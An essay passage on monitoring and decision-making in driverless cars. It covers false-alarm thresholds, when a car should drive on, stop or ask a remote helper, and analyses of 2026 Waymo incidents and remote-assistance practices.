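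δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

Here δ is the intended error rate, e_t is 1 if the car came closer than the prediction and margin allowed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of correction. A lower δ_t means a wider margin. With the paper's values of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each error lowers δ_t by 0.0045 and each correct prediction raises it by 0.0005, so δ_t stays level on average when one prediction in ten is wrong.

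The guarantee covers only the long-run average. After T steps, the observed error rate is within about 181/T of the intended one, so guaranteeing a difference of at most one percentage point takes 18,100 steps, or about half an hour at ten steps a second. Errors can also cluster. If δ_t starts at 0.1, the monitor could make about 22 errors in a row before δ_t reaches zero, and a car at 50 km/h would travel about 30 metres in that time.

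A more basic limitation is that the update needs the true outcome. A car can check a predicted distance half a second later, but it usually can't find out whether an object it flagged was really unfamiliar, or whether it missed one that was. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor knows the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, which a deceptive or unfamiliar input puts in doubt. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) makes a related objection to this family of methods. These methods correct the range around a forecast, whereas an alarm threshold depends on the monitor's own scores being exchangeable.

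Adaptive methods look useful for monitoring predictions of movement, because the car soon observes the result. For anomaly scores, recalibrating on recent journeys that humans have reviewed is probably better, even though the review takes time, so the car's threshold will be outdated when conditions change suddenly.

### Separate thresholds for slowing, asking and stopping

A car can use a low threshold for slowing down and a high one for a hard stop, because a needless slowdown usually does less harm. Suppose a developer accepts one needless slowdown an hour, one needless question to a remote human every 20 hours, and one needless hard stop every 1,000 hours. If the developer calibrates on the highest score in each hour of ordinary driving, the question threshold would need at least 19 hours of recordings and the stopping threshold at least 999. For the slowdown threshold, the developer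 could use six-minute blocks with a 10% false alarm rate per block, which would require at least nine blocks. The recordings would also have to cover the seasons, streets and times of day in which the car will drive.

The thresholds can also differ in how long the score has to stay high. A car could ease off after one flagged frame, brake gently after three in five, and ask for help only if the score stays high for two seconds, since remote helpers have limited time. Slowing down early means the car travels less distance while it waits. The threshold for ending a response should be lower than the one for starting it, or the car may repeatedly brake and accelerate as the score moves around a single threshold.

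If the software can estimate the probability p that a detected object is real, Taylor and colleagues' cost calculation gives the cutoff directly. Let λ be the number of false alarms that the developer would accept to avoid one miss. Keeping a doubtful detection costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp, so the software should keep it when:

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

A λ of 4 gives a cutoff of 20%, and a λ of 99 gives 1%. Each response would have its own λ, depending on the harm it can cause or prevent. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, which can become unreliable in bad weather. In fog, 17% of the detections near a 9.1% cutoff were real objects, so the software was underestimating how likely they were to be real.

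Thresholds may also need to vary with speed. A fast car has to react to objects while they are further away and has fewer frames to decide, which favours a lower threshold for slowing gently. The threshold for hard braking need not be lower too, because a needless hard stop is more dangerous at high speed.

A method from robotics may be useful for thresholds that vary by place. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a threshold that changes during a robot's task but still limits false alarms over the whole run. Ordinary trips have no shared timeline, but a shuttle on a fixed route could use its position instead of the time. A developer might then raise the threshold at a junction where shadows cause frequent false alarms, though the monitor would also be most likely to miss something there.

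Dividing the data in this way leaves fewer examples for setting each threshold and may bring little benefit. Taylor and colleagues found that separate thresholds for different weather conditions gave a combined penalty for misses and false alarms between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold. Separate thresholds still make sense when the aim is to keep misses below a limit in every condition.

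### Evidence for a safety case

A safety case has to connect the chosen threshold to a hazard. Hodge and colleagues describe how developers start from safety requirements for the whole system, work out how each component could contribute to a hazard, and derive requirements for that component. For a car that might hit debris, the monitor could be required to flag an object 20 centimetres high at 105 metres often enough, and within one second. A second requirement would limit needless hard braking. "AUROC above 99%" would be an unsuitable requirement because it specifies neither a threshold nor a distance.

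Developers would then have to fix the threshold before the final test. If they try several on that test and report the best, the result will probably be too favourable. Hodge and colleagues call for independent testers and for separate training and verification data. Dario and colleagues' test of the runway monitors has a useful format for reporting results: the share of inputs on which the monitor catches an error, misses an error, or rejects the input needlessly. For driving, the report should also give the delay before each alarm and the number of separate alarms per hour.

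The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. To show with 95% confidence that needless hard stops occur less than once in 1,000 hours, a developer needs about 3,000 hours of representative driving without one. To show with the same confidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of a certain kind of object, it has to catch 59 out of 59 independent examples. Passing such a test with traffic cones would be little evidence that the monitor would catch ladders, so the developer has to list the kinds of object tested in the safety case and explain why they are enough.

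The evidence can also go out of date. Hodge and colleagues want the system to keep checking its design assumptions on the road and to log anything that contradicts them. They also want a plan for responding to each kind of alert. For a threshold, this could mean comparing recent scores with the calibration scores and reviewing the threshold if the two sets diverge. Updating the perception model changes the scores, so the developer would also have to recalibrate before releasing the update.

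False alarms are much easier to find in road data than missed detections. A needless stop appears in the log, but, as Taylor and colleagues note, a miss leaves no trace while the car is driving. To find missed hazards, developers therefore have to search recordings of uneventful journeys, including a random sample in which the monitor raised no alarm.

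## Choosing between driving on, stopping and asking

An alarm means that the car may have misperceived the road, but the best response depends on the consequences of each possible mistake. If the car is unsure whether a lane is closed, it can drive on, stop or ask a remote human, and each can be the most dangerous choice in some circumstances.

### When asking is worth the cost

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. If its top label has probability P of being correct and an error has loss C, the expected loss from answering is (1 − P)·C. Declining has a fixed loss A, so the classifier should decline when 1 − P is greater than A/C.

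A car that declines to decide still needs an answer from someone, and that person can be wrong. Let p be the chance of an error if the car drives on, and q the chance of an error after asking. The average costs are:

drive on: p·C

ask: A + q·C

Asking is cheaper when (p − q)·C > A, or equivalently when:

p > q + A/C

Suppose an error is 10,000 times as bad as asking a question, and the helper's answer leads to an error with probability q = 0.001. The car should then ask if p, its chance of error if it drives on, exceeds 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011. If q rises to 0.01, the cutoff rises to 0.0101, so a car with a 0.5% chance of error should drive on. At q = 0.05, the car should ask only if p exceeds about 5%.

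Most of the cutoff comes from the helper's error rate, q. Removing the penalty for asking would lower the cutoff only from 0.0011 to 0.001, while halving q would lower it to 0.0006. The relevant q is the error rate on the scenes the car asks about. A helper who is right 99.9% of the time overall may do much worse on ambiguous gestures and half-hidden signs, which are the scenes most likely to prompt a question.

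The rule needs a more accurate p than perception models usually provide. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.0011 in a certain kind of scene, a developer would need about 2,700 independent examples without an error. For rare scenes, p is therefore partly a guess, and the developer must decide how cautious to make it.

### Stopping as a third choice

Stopping has a penalty S, which includes the delay, recovering the car and the risk that another vehicle hits it. The car should choose whichever of driving on, stopping and asking has the lowest penalty. In the table, the penalty is 1 unit for one question, 10,000 for an error and 30 for ending the trip on a quiet street.

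| p | q | Drive on | Ask | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.001 | 5 | 11 | 30 | Drive on |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 20 | 11 | 30 | Ask |
| 0.002 | 0.005 | 20 | 51 | 30 | Drive on |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 100 | 51 | 30 | Stop |

With these costs, a helper is useful only if q is below 0.0029. If q is higher, stopping is always better than asking, so the car should drive on when p is below 0.003 and stop otherwise.

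On a freeway, asking carries a higher penalty because the car may have to wait for the answer in a live lane. If that wait adds 200 units, the total penalty for asking is 201 before counting the helper's errors. With q = 0.001, asking then beats driving on only when p exceeds 2.1%, about 19 times the cutoff on the quiet street. A wide shoulder to wait on would lower the cutoff.

Slowing down can reduce both p and C. It works well for a doubtful object in the lane, but badly for a hazard that is just as impassable at low speed, such as deep water.

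### Learning which questions to pass on

Asking for help whenever the car's confidence is low doesn't account for what the helper is good at. Suppose a model reads cones correctly 95% of the time and pedestrians' gestures 90% of the time, while a helper gets 99% of the cones right but only 85% of the gestures. A confidence cutoff would send the gestures to the helper first and increase the number of errors, while asking about the cones would reduce it.

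Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model to make this choice, which they call learning to defer. For each training example with correct answer y, model answer m and helper answer h, the loss is:

(1 − s)·ℓ(y, m) + s·( ℓ(y, h) + a )

Here s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and a is the penalty for asking. If every deferred example carried the same penalty, the formula would reduce to Chow's problem. Including h lets the model learn where the helper does better.

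Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned the choice into one extra output. A classifier with K labels gets a further output, "defer", and softmax covers all K + 1. In the simplest version, where every error costs the same and asking is free, the loss for one example is:

−log p_y − [h = y]·log p_defer

The bracket is 1 when the helper was right and 0 otherwise, so training raises the "defer" output for the kinds of scene the helper gets right. Let η_k be the true probability of label k for a given input, and r the probability that the helper is right. The outputs that minimise the average loss are p_k = η_k/(1 + r) and p_defer = r/(1 + r). "Defer" is therefore the largest output exactly when r is greater than every η_k, which is when the helper is more likely to be right than the model's best possible answer. If the probabilities are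 0.7 for "lane open" and 0.3 for "lane closed", and the helper is right 90% of the time, the outputs for "lane open", "lane closed" and "defer" are 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, so the car asks for help. If the helper is right only 60% of the time, "lane open" has the largest output and the car uses its own answer.

The proof assumes unlimited training data and a flexible enough model. It also assumes that future helpers will answer as the recorded ones did, which may not be true if they are busier, see poorer video or have less time. Both papers relied largely on simulated helpers, so they provide little evidence about tired or hurried people.

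The "defer" output comes from the same network as the other outputs, so an unfamiliar input can make it just as unreliable. A network that was never trained on a certain kind of road closure has no recorded answers from which to learn that a human would interpret it better. Learning to defer therefore suits recurring problems, but the car would still need a separate anomaly score to detect new ones.

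### Asking when several options remain

Another method has the robot ask for help when its software cannot narrow the options to one. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues have a language model propose several actions and give each a probability. In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. Conformal calibration, explained earlier for alarm thresholds, sets the probability an option needs to stay on the list. The robot acts if one option remains and asks for help if there are more.

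A car near some cones might assign probabilities of 0.55 to "keep left", 0.35 to "enter the gap" and 0.10 to "stop". With a calibrated cutoff of 0.2, two options remain, so the car asks for help. If the probabilities were 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, it would keep left without asking.

Calibration keeps the right option on the list in at least 1 − ε of cases, on average. The robot picks that option if it is the only one listed, and otherwise asks the helper, who is assumed to pick it. The success rate for a single decision is therefore at least 1 − ε. If the helper can be wrong, those errors raise the limit on failures above ε. For example, if ε is 1%, the robot asks in 10% of cases and the helper answers 2% of those questions wrongly, then up to 1.2% of decisions could fail.

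The method ignores how serious each mistake would be. It would ask for help if two harmless options remained, such as slowing to 20 or 25 km/h, but not if the only remaining option was dangerous. Its limit is also an average over all scenes, whereas the cost rule applies to the scene in front of the car. Lowering ε to 0.0011 would require at least 909 calibration scenes.

### Whether the answer can arrive in time

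A question is useful only if the answer comes before the car has to act. For a stationary obstacle at distance d, a car with speed v and braking rate a must start braking after:

t = ( d − v²/(2a) ) / v

At 50 km/h, with an obstacle 100 metres ahead and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car has 5.8 seconds before it must start braking. At 70 mph (113 km/h), it needs 98 of the 100 metres to stop, which leaves less than a tenth of a second. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the transport journalist Andrew Hawkins also called the delay in communicating with remote operators a big problem at 70 mph.

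The car can gain time by slowing down as soon as it asks for help. If the obstacle is 200 metres ahead and the car keeps going at 70 mph, it has 3.3 seconds before it must brake at 5 metres per second squared. If it immediately brakes half as hard, it takes 12.5 seconds to stop and ends up about 4 metres short of the obstacle. The helper can answer at any point in those 12.5 seconds, and the car can speed up again if the lane is open. But drivers behind have to slow down for what may be a false alarm.

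This only works if the car has noticed the problem. It also accounts only for danger in the car's own path, but on a busy freeway a vehicle from behind may reach a slowing car before the helper answers.

### Keeping a fallback manoeuvre available

A car on a freeway can reach a minimal risk condition by pulling onto the shoulder, leaving at the next exit or braking in its lane. Some of these manoeuvres become impossible as the car moves. If the shoulder ends at a bridge in 300 metres, a car that waits 15 seconds for an answer at 70 mph will no longer be able to use it.

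A planner can guard against this by looking for a path whose first part fits both the intended manoeuvre and a safe stop. It stores the stop and searches again a fraction of a second later. If it finds a new path with its own safe stop, it replaces the stored one; otherwise, the car carries out the stored stop. A car that starts with a safe stop therefore always has one, as long as other road users move within the range the planner allowed for and the perception system is right about which space is free. Sinha and colleagues' planner similarly keeps several manoeuvres possible while a language model chooses between them.

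For an unclear lane closure ahead, with τ seconds until the next decision, the distance left must be at least:

v·τ + v²/(2a)

With τ = 0.5 seconds and the same braking rate, the stopping distance is 26 metres at 50 km/h and 6 metres at 20 km/h. The car can move closer as it slows, which may give it a better view of the cones. But the calculation fails if the planner treats the closed lane as free space, because the car may then stop among construction workers.

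Braking in the lane is nearly always possible, but it can be dangerous. Suppose the car stops just beyond a bend and a driver approaching at 70 mph sees it from 100 metres. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and the same braking rate, the driver travels 47 metres before braking and hits the stopped car at about 47 mph. Passengers may also get out into traffic, and the stopped car can hold up an ambulance. A developer who assigns no penalty to stopping ignores these risks.

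### Flooded roads

Several failures in 2026 at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, show where such a rule can go wrong. In the clearest case of a car recognising a hazard and choosing badly, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. It detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed, according to the company's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). A recall of this kind usually means a software change rather than a return to a workshop.

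Suppose the car estimated a 10% chance that the water was too deep. With the figures used above, driving on would have an expected loss of 1,000 units, compared with 200 for waiting in a live lane, so the car should have stopped. It may have driven on because the software overestimated the benefit of slowing down. If slowing reduced the loss from an error from 10,000 units to 1,000, the expected loss from driving on would be only 100. That reduction might be reasonable for a small piece of debris, but a slow car can still lose control in deep water. Waymo's filing leaves the cause field blank and does not show whether the car asked for help.

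As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to stop them from operating when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. This keeps cars away from floods instead of improving how they decide what to do when they meet one, and it depends on predicting the flood. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The problem seems to have continued into the autumn, since *Waymo Doesn’t Do Freeways, Can’t Drive In The Rain* (Binkowski, 2026) links to an Engadget report that Waymo had paused service in San Francisco after cars got stuck on flooded streets.

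### Closed freeway lanes

In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times, including five times on one day. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes these events to a failure to recognise the signs. No adjustment to the penalty for asking would have helped, because a car that reads a closed ramp as open computes a low p and drives on. The five events on one day also show why the harm from errors can't be judged one car at a time, since cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place until someone intervenes.

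The cause is less clear for the events of 18 May, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway too highly "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first would be a bad choice and the second a perception error. Waymo's explanation does not specify whether one or both applied to each car, and the other dangers are not identified in the NHTSA filing.

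Passenger Elliot Slade's account of a ride in May fits either explanation. He told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that the lanes were merging, there were construction signs and lights, and the car sped up. A company representative later called the car, according to The Washington Times (2026). The call does not show that the car had asked for help, because the company may have noticed the problem some other way.

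According to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, Phil Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests that Waymo has struggled with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, because it moved to end-to-end AI that learns from examples instead of written rules. On this view, the closures are semantic anomalies, because cones and open lanes are both familiar and only their arrangement is unusual. This is an outsider's opinion, which Waymo neither confirms nor rules out in its filing.

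Waymo's June update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also added more remote assistance for cars that enter a construction zone. That help could get a car out safely, but it would come too late to inform the decision to enter. Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July.

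The update did not solve the problem. In a November recall filing (26E086000), Waymo reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to the car news site AutoSpies. None caused a collision or injury. Clubic points out that the last three came three days after Waymo had adjusted where its cars could drive in order to reduce this risk. In one of the earlier incidents, which Kelety (2026) dates to 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame.

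Eleven incidents in 40 days is about one in 260,000 trips for a service with more than half a million trips a week. That rate probably understates p in the cost rule, the chance of error when a car meets a closed lane, because most of those trips may never have used a freeway and few would have met a closed lane. Calculating p requires knowing how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly. Press accounts of the November events do not show whether any of the cars asked for help, or whether they recognised the closures and drove in anyway.

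### The police traffic break

In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all lanes of a freeway to hold back traffic so that others can clear the road ahead. On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break. Several officers had to block its path with their cars before it stayed back, according to the California Highway Patrol's account in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

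The car steered around the patrol cars, so it had probably detected them as vehicles. It may not have recognized the order to stay behind them, or it may have recognized the order but prioritized something else. The Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident, but the car may still have contacted the company's remote helpers.

A human driver can respond correctly to a traffic break without knowing what it is. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by his first one and staying behind the police cars anyway. The cost rule also supports staying behind. Following slowly causes a short delay, and there is little danger of being hit from behind because the surrounding traffic is slow too. If the delay is as bad as asking one question, staying behind is worthwhile whenever the chance that passing is wrong exceeds one in 10,000. A cautious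 default for flashing police lights would have been enough for this decision, without a remote human.

### An officer out of view

A different failure led to a crash on 8 May, when a Waymo car correctly stopped at a junction but moved off too soon. One of the officers directing traffic by hand had signalled it to stop. According to AutoSpies' description of filing 26E087000, passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the car had followed the officer's directions before losing sight of the officer.

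The car would have needed to remember the order after the officer disappeared from view. Suppose such orders last 30 seconds on average, with the same chance of ending at each moment. Two seconds after losing sight of the officer, the chance that the order still applies is:

e^(−2/30) = 94%

Moving off would therefore very probably be wrong, even if the junction looks clear. After two minutes out of view, the chance falls to 1.8%, still well above the 0.11% cutoff for asking. This would be a good time to ask a remote human, because the car has already stopped and so waiting for an answer adds little danger. Neither account shows whether the car asked.

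NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall of cars that also stopped correctly but moved too early, setting off while a school bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Cars therefore need a rule for when to start moving again as well as one for when to stop. Waymo finished updating its cars' response to officers on 6 November, nearly six months after the crash.

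### Restrictions on freeway driving

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing cars without a human driver on the state's freeways. In its statement to CBS News, the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones, and also cited the traffic break. It noted that the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective action. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other US markets too.

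The DMV will consider lifting the ban when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Better detection alone would not meet that condition, as the flood case shows. In late November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for the closed-lane recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles, and was making no freeway trips in the meantime.

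Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on surface streets. At lower speeds, a car has more time to ask for help, and stopping is less likely to cause a serious crash. Stopped cars can still disrupt a city, as Waymo's did during a power cut in San Francisco.

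## How remote helpers answer, and what happens when they are wrong

After a car asks a remote human for help, it has to receive an answer, check it and act on it, and any of these steps can go wrong. Much of the public information about this process comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Six of them (May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) develop driverless passenger cars, and the seventh, Aurora, develops driverless trucks.

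### Following one request

Suppose a car approaches roadworks where oddly placed cones could be closing either of two lanes. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses a similar example. The automated driving system (ADS) sends a question about which lane is closed, and software passes it to an available helper whom Waymo has certified for that type of request.

Waymo's helpers don't watch its cars for problems, so the car has to request help. Aurora's trucks also have to request it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when human judgement is useful. But because the vehicle has to make the request, it gets no help with a mistake its software hasn't noticed, such as reading a closed ramp as open.

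While waiting for an answer, the ADS keeps driving and reassessing the scene. In the example, the car might slow down and detect, as it gets closer, that the cones lead into the left lane. According to Waymo's letter, the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of requests before a helper answers. Motional's cars are usually stopped or moving very slowly while they wait.

Waymo's helpers see a 3D picture of what the car has detected around it and live video from its exterior cameras, which they can rewind. Zoox's helpers also see the automated driving system's planned next move.

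The simplest answer is a fact, such as "the right lane is closed", and the ADS still plans the route. A helper may instead approve a plan the car has proposed. At Motional, the helper can also suggest an alternative, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. In the most complex cases, a Waymo helper proposes a path. A wrong path can do more harm than a wrong fact, because proposing a path implies that the car can safely and legally drive all of it.

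The ADS then checks the answer against its sensors. In a video Waymo published, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. Miller (2026), an outside observer, writes in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous* that if the advice conflicts with the sensor data, the car can ask for clarification, or refuse and stay where it is. None of the companies told Markey how much conflict it takes for the car to refuse.

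Helpers also respond after crashes. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, a helper in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

### What each company lets a helper do

The table summarises the seven letters.

| Company | When the vehicle asks | What the helper can do | If the vehicle can't reach a helper |
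|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In certain scenarios, such as an unusual road closure | Give information or advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | When its plan may go beyond pre-approved behaviour | Approve the plan or suggest another | Not described |
| Motional | In unusual or ambiguous situations | Approve a plan, suggest a path, or direct the car to a safe stop | Moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
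| Nuro | When it is uncertain or the situation is unusual | Give limited, structured input | Enters a safe state |
| Tesla | When the ADS or a rider requests help | Give advice, change the path, move the car slightly, reboot systems and, as a last resort, drive | Not described |
| Waymo | In ambiguous situations, even if it could proceed | Answer questions, suggest a lane or path | Drives on until it finds a place to pull over |
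| Zoox | When it needs more input | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Keeps driving, and can pull over by itself |

Waymo's cars may ask for help even when the automated driving system (ADS) "can confidently proceed", which the company calls a safety redundancy. The number of requests therefore doesn't measure how many situations the cars couldn't handle. Asking more often also exposes the car to more wrong answers. When the helper is more likely to be wrong than the car, asking helps only if the ADS combines the answer with its own estimate.

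May Mobility's helpers act more like supervisors who grant permission. They approve plans that may take the car outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The ADS must then validate the approved plan, and can still reject, adjust or delay it. For example, if a helper approved crossing a solid line to get around a parked lorry, the ADS could still check for oncoming traffic, but it could no longer rely on the rule against crossing the line, because the helper had waived it.

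Tesla gives its helpers the most control. They can nudge the car forwards or backwards over a short distance, and if everything else has failed, they can drive it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't exceed 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a car from a compromising position without waiting for someone to arrive. The low speed limits the risk, but a car at 10 mph still covers 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds, so a helper with delayed video could hit a person standing close to the car.

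Waymo says it has never used remote driving, though it has developed a tool that comes close. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained helper can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

Most of the companies rely on the car to stop safely without a helper. Aurora requires that a helper's failure to respond not affect the truck's safety. That requirement is sensible, but it may be hardest to meet in the scenes where the car asks for help. A car that can't tell which lane the cones close may also be unable to tell whether it can stop safely beyond them.

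### Transmission delay and the time to an answer

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report based on the letters and follow-up questions, compares the delays between vehicles and helpers. These are one-way figures, in milliseconds:

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from car to helper, 80 back | – |
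| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Waymo, US helpers | 150 | – |
| Waymo, helpers in the Philippines | 250 | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |

Aurora and Tesla provided neither figure. Waymo's figures are medians, which Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares to the blink of an eye. But this is only the time that data takes to travel. The time to an answer is:

T = t_up + t_wait + t_review + t_down

Here t_up and t_down are the transmission delays in each direction, t_wait is the time until a helper is free, and t_review is the time the helper needs to understand the scene and respond. Waymo gives the average total only as "a matter of seconds".

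Suppose waiting and review together take 6 seconds. With Waymo's median delays, the total is 6.3 seconds for a helper in the United States and 6.5 seconds for one in the Philippines. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 88 metres in the first case and 90 in the second. The extra overseas delay adds only about 3% to the total time for this kind of request, although Markey's office emphasises that the overseas delay itself is two-thirds longer.

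Transmission delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance, because a remote driver continuously corrects the car's movement using video that is out of date. Markey's office cites research by Neumeier and colleagues (2019) suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office also notes that neither research nor any federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

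The main concern with remote assistance is that an answer may no longer be true when it arrives. A pedestrian walks about 9 metres in 6.5 seconds, so "the crossing is clear" would be useless if it arrived that late. "The right lane is closed" will probably stay true for hours. An answer about a school bus's signals falls between these two, because the driver can switch them on or off while the helper is answering.

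### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for these signals on an undivided road like this one. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction.

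According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo car's side of the road. A helper in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

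The car's first response was therefore right. It would have obeyed the law by staying where it was, but the helper's wrong answer prompted it to move.

### Why the check did not stop the car

All seven companies told Markey that the ADS can refuse unsafe advice. Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The NTSB has not explained why the ADS accepted the answer, but a likely reason is that a false statement is harder to check than a dangerous path.

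If a helper draws a path through a cyclist, the ADS can detect the cyclist and reject the path. In Austin, the road ahead may well have been clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The danger was that a child might step out, and the bus's signals exist to protect against that. The ADS could have rejected the helper's answer only if it relied on its own reading of the signals, which was what it had asked the helper about. Zoox told Markey that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but a car can check guidance only against what it has perceived correctly.

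The ADS can still give some weight to its own estimate. Suppose it gives a probability b that the signals are active, and the helper has an error rate h whether they are active or not. After a "No", the probability that they are active is:

b·h / ( b·h + (1 − b)·(1 − h) )

With h = 1%, one "No" lowers an initial estimate of 50% to 1%, 70% to 2.3%, and 99% only to 50%. A car that was nearly certain the signals were active should therefore stay stopped after one "No". Even a 1% chance that the signals are active is too high to justify driving past children when waiting would take perhaps half a minute. The NTSB's account does not include the car's own estimate or how the software used the answer.

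A developer could also treat the two answers differently. A "Yes" would be enough to keep the car stopped, but a "No" would need support from the car's sensors or a second helper before the car could move. The car would sometimes wait needlessly behind parked buses, but a wrong "No" could no longer release it by itself.

### Possible causes of the wrong answer

The NTSB has established that the helper gave a wrong answer, but not why. Markey's office asked whether the helper held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The helper was in Michigan, and Waymo's helpers without US licences work in the Philippines. A slow connection could explain the error only if the video showed the scene from before the driver extended the stop arms, which were still out when the car passed.

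Poor visibility is a possible cause. The car was facing east about half an hour after sunrise, so low sun could have washed out the lights in the camera image. The NTSB reports clear weather and daylight but does not mention glare. Flashing lights can also look dark in a single frame, though the stop arms should still have been visible.

Other drivers may also have influenced the helper. Four human drivers had passed the bus before the helper answered, which could have made it look as if the signals were off. The helper may instead have misunderstood the question or pressed the wrong button. The NTSB has published no evidence for or against any of these explanations.

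Waymo partly blamed the car's own software for some of the incidents behind its 2025 school bus recall. It had updated the software on 17 November, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In the 12 January case, the car also stopped, then drove on after a helper's answer. It isn't known how many of the other cases involved a helper.

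Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met with the school district in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that Waymo considered the lights' appearance a possible cause of the errors, but does not show that it was.

### Later investigations

The NTSB's preliminary account dates from 3 March 2026, and the agency had not announced a probable cause by September. CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects 12 to 24 months.

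On 9 November, NHTSA opened a separate review of the 2025 recall, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the software update. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) also describes the review as a test of whether the recall worked. NHTSA plans to find out what caused the later incidents, which could show whether helpers repeatedly gave wrong answers.

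Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March. That is encouraging, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and citations depend on someone recording the violation. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see the cars.

### When a helper shares the car's mistake

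A remote helper watching the same video can correct the car when the image contains the right information, as with the shadow mistaken for an obstacle. If glare hides the bus's lights, or a lorry hides the officer directing traffic, the helper can't see them either.

Helpers can therefore do much worse on the scenes the car asks about than they do overall. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with school buses, glare washes out the signals 20 times. The car asks for help in all 20 and in 10 of the 980 clear cases. If helpers are wrong about 20% of the washed-out images and 0.1% of the clear ones, their error rate would be 0.5% over all 1,000 encounters but about 13% on the 30 the car asks about.

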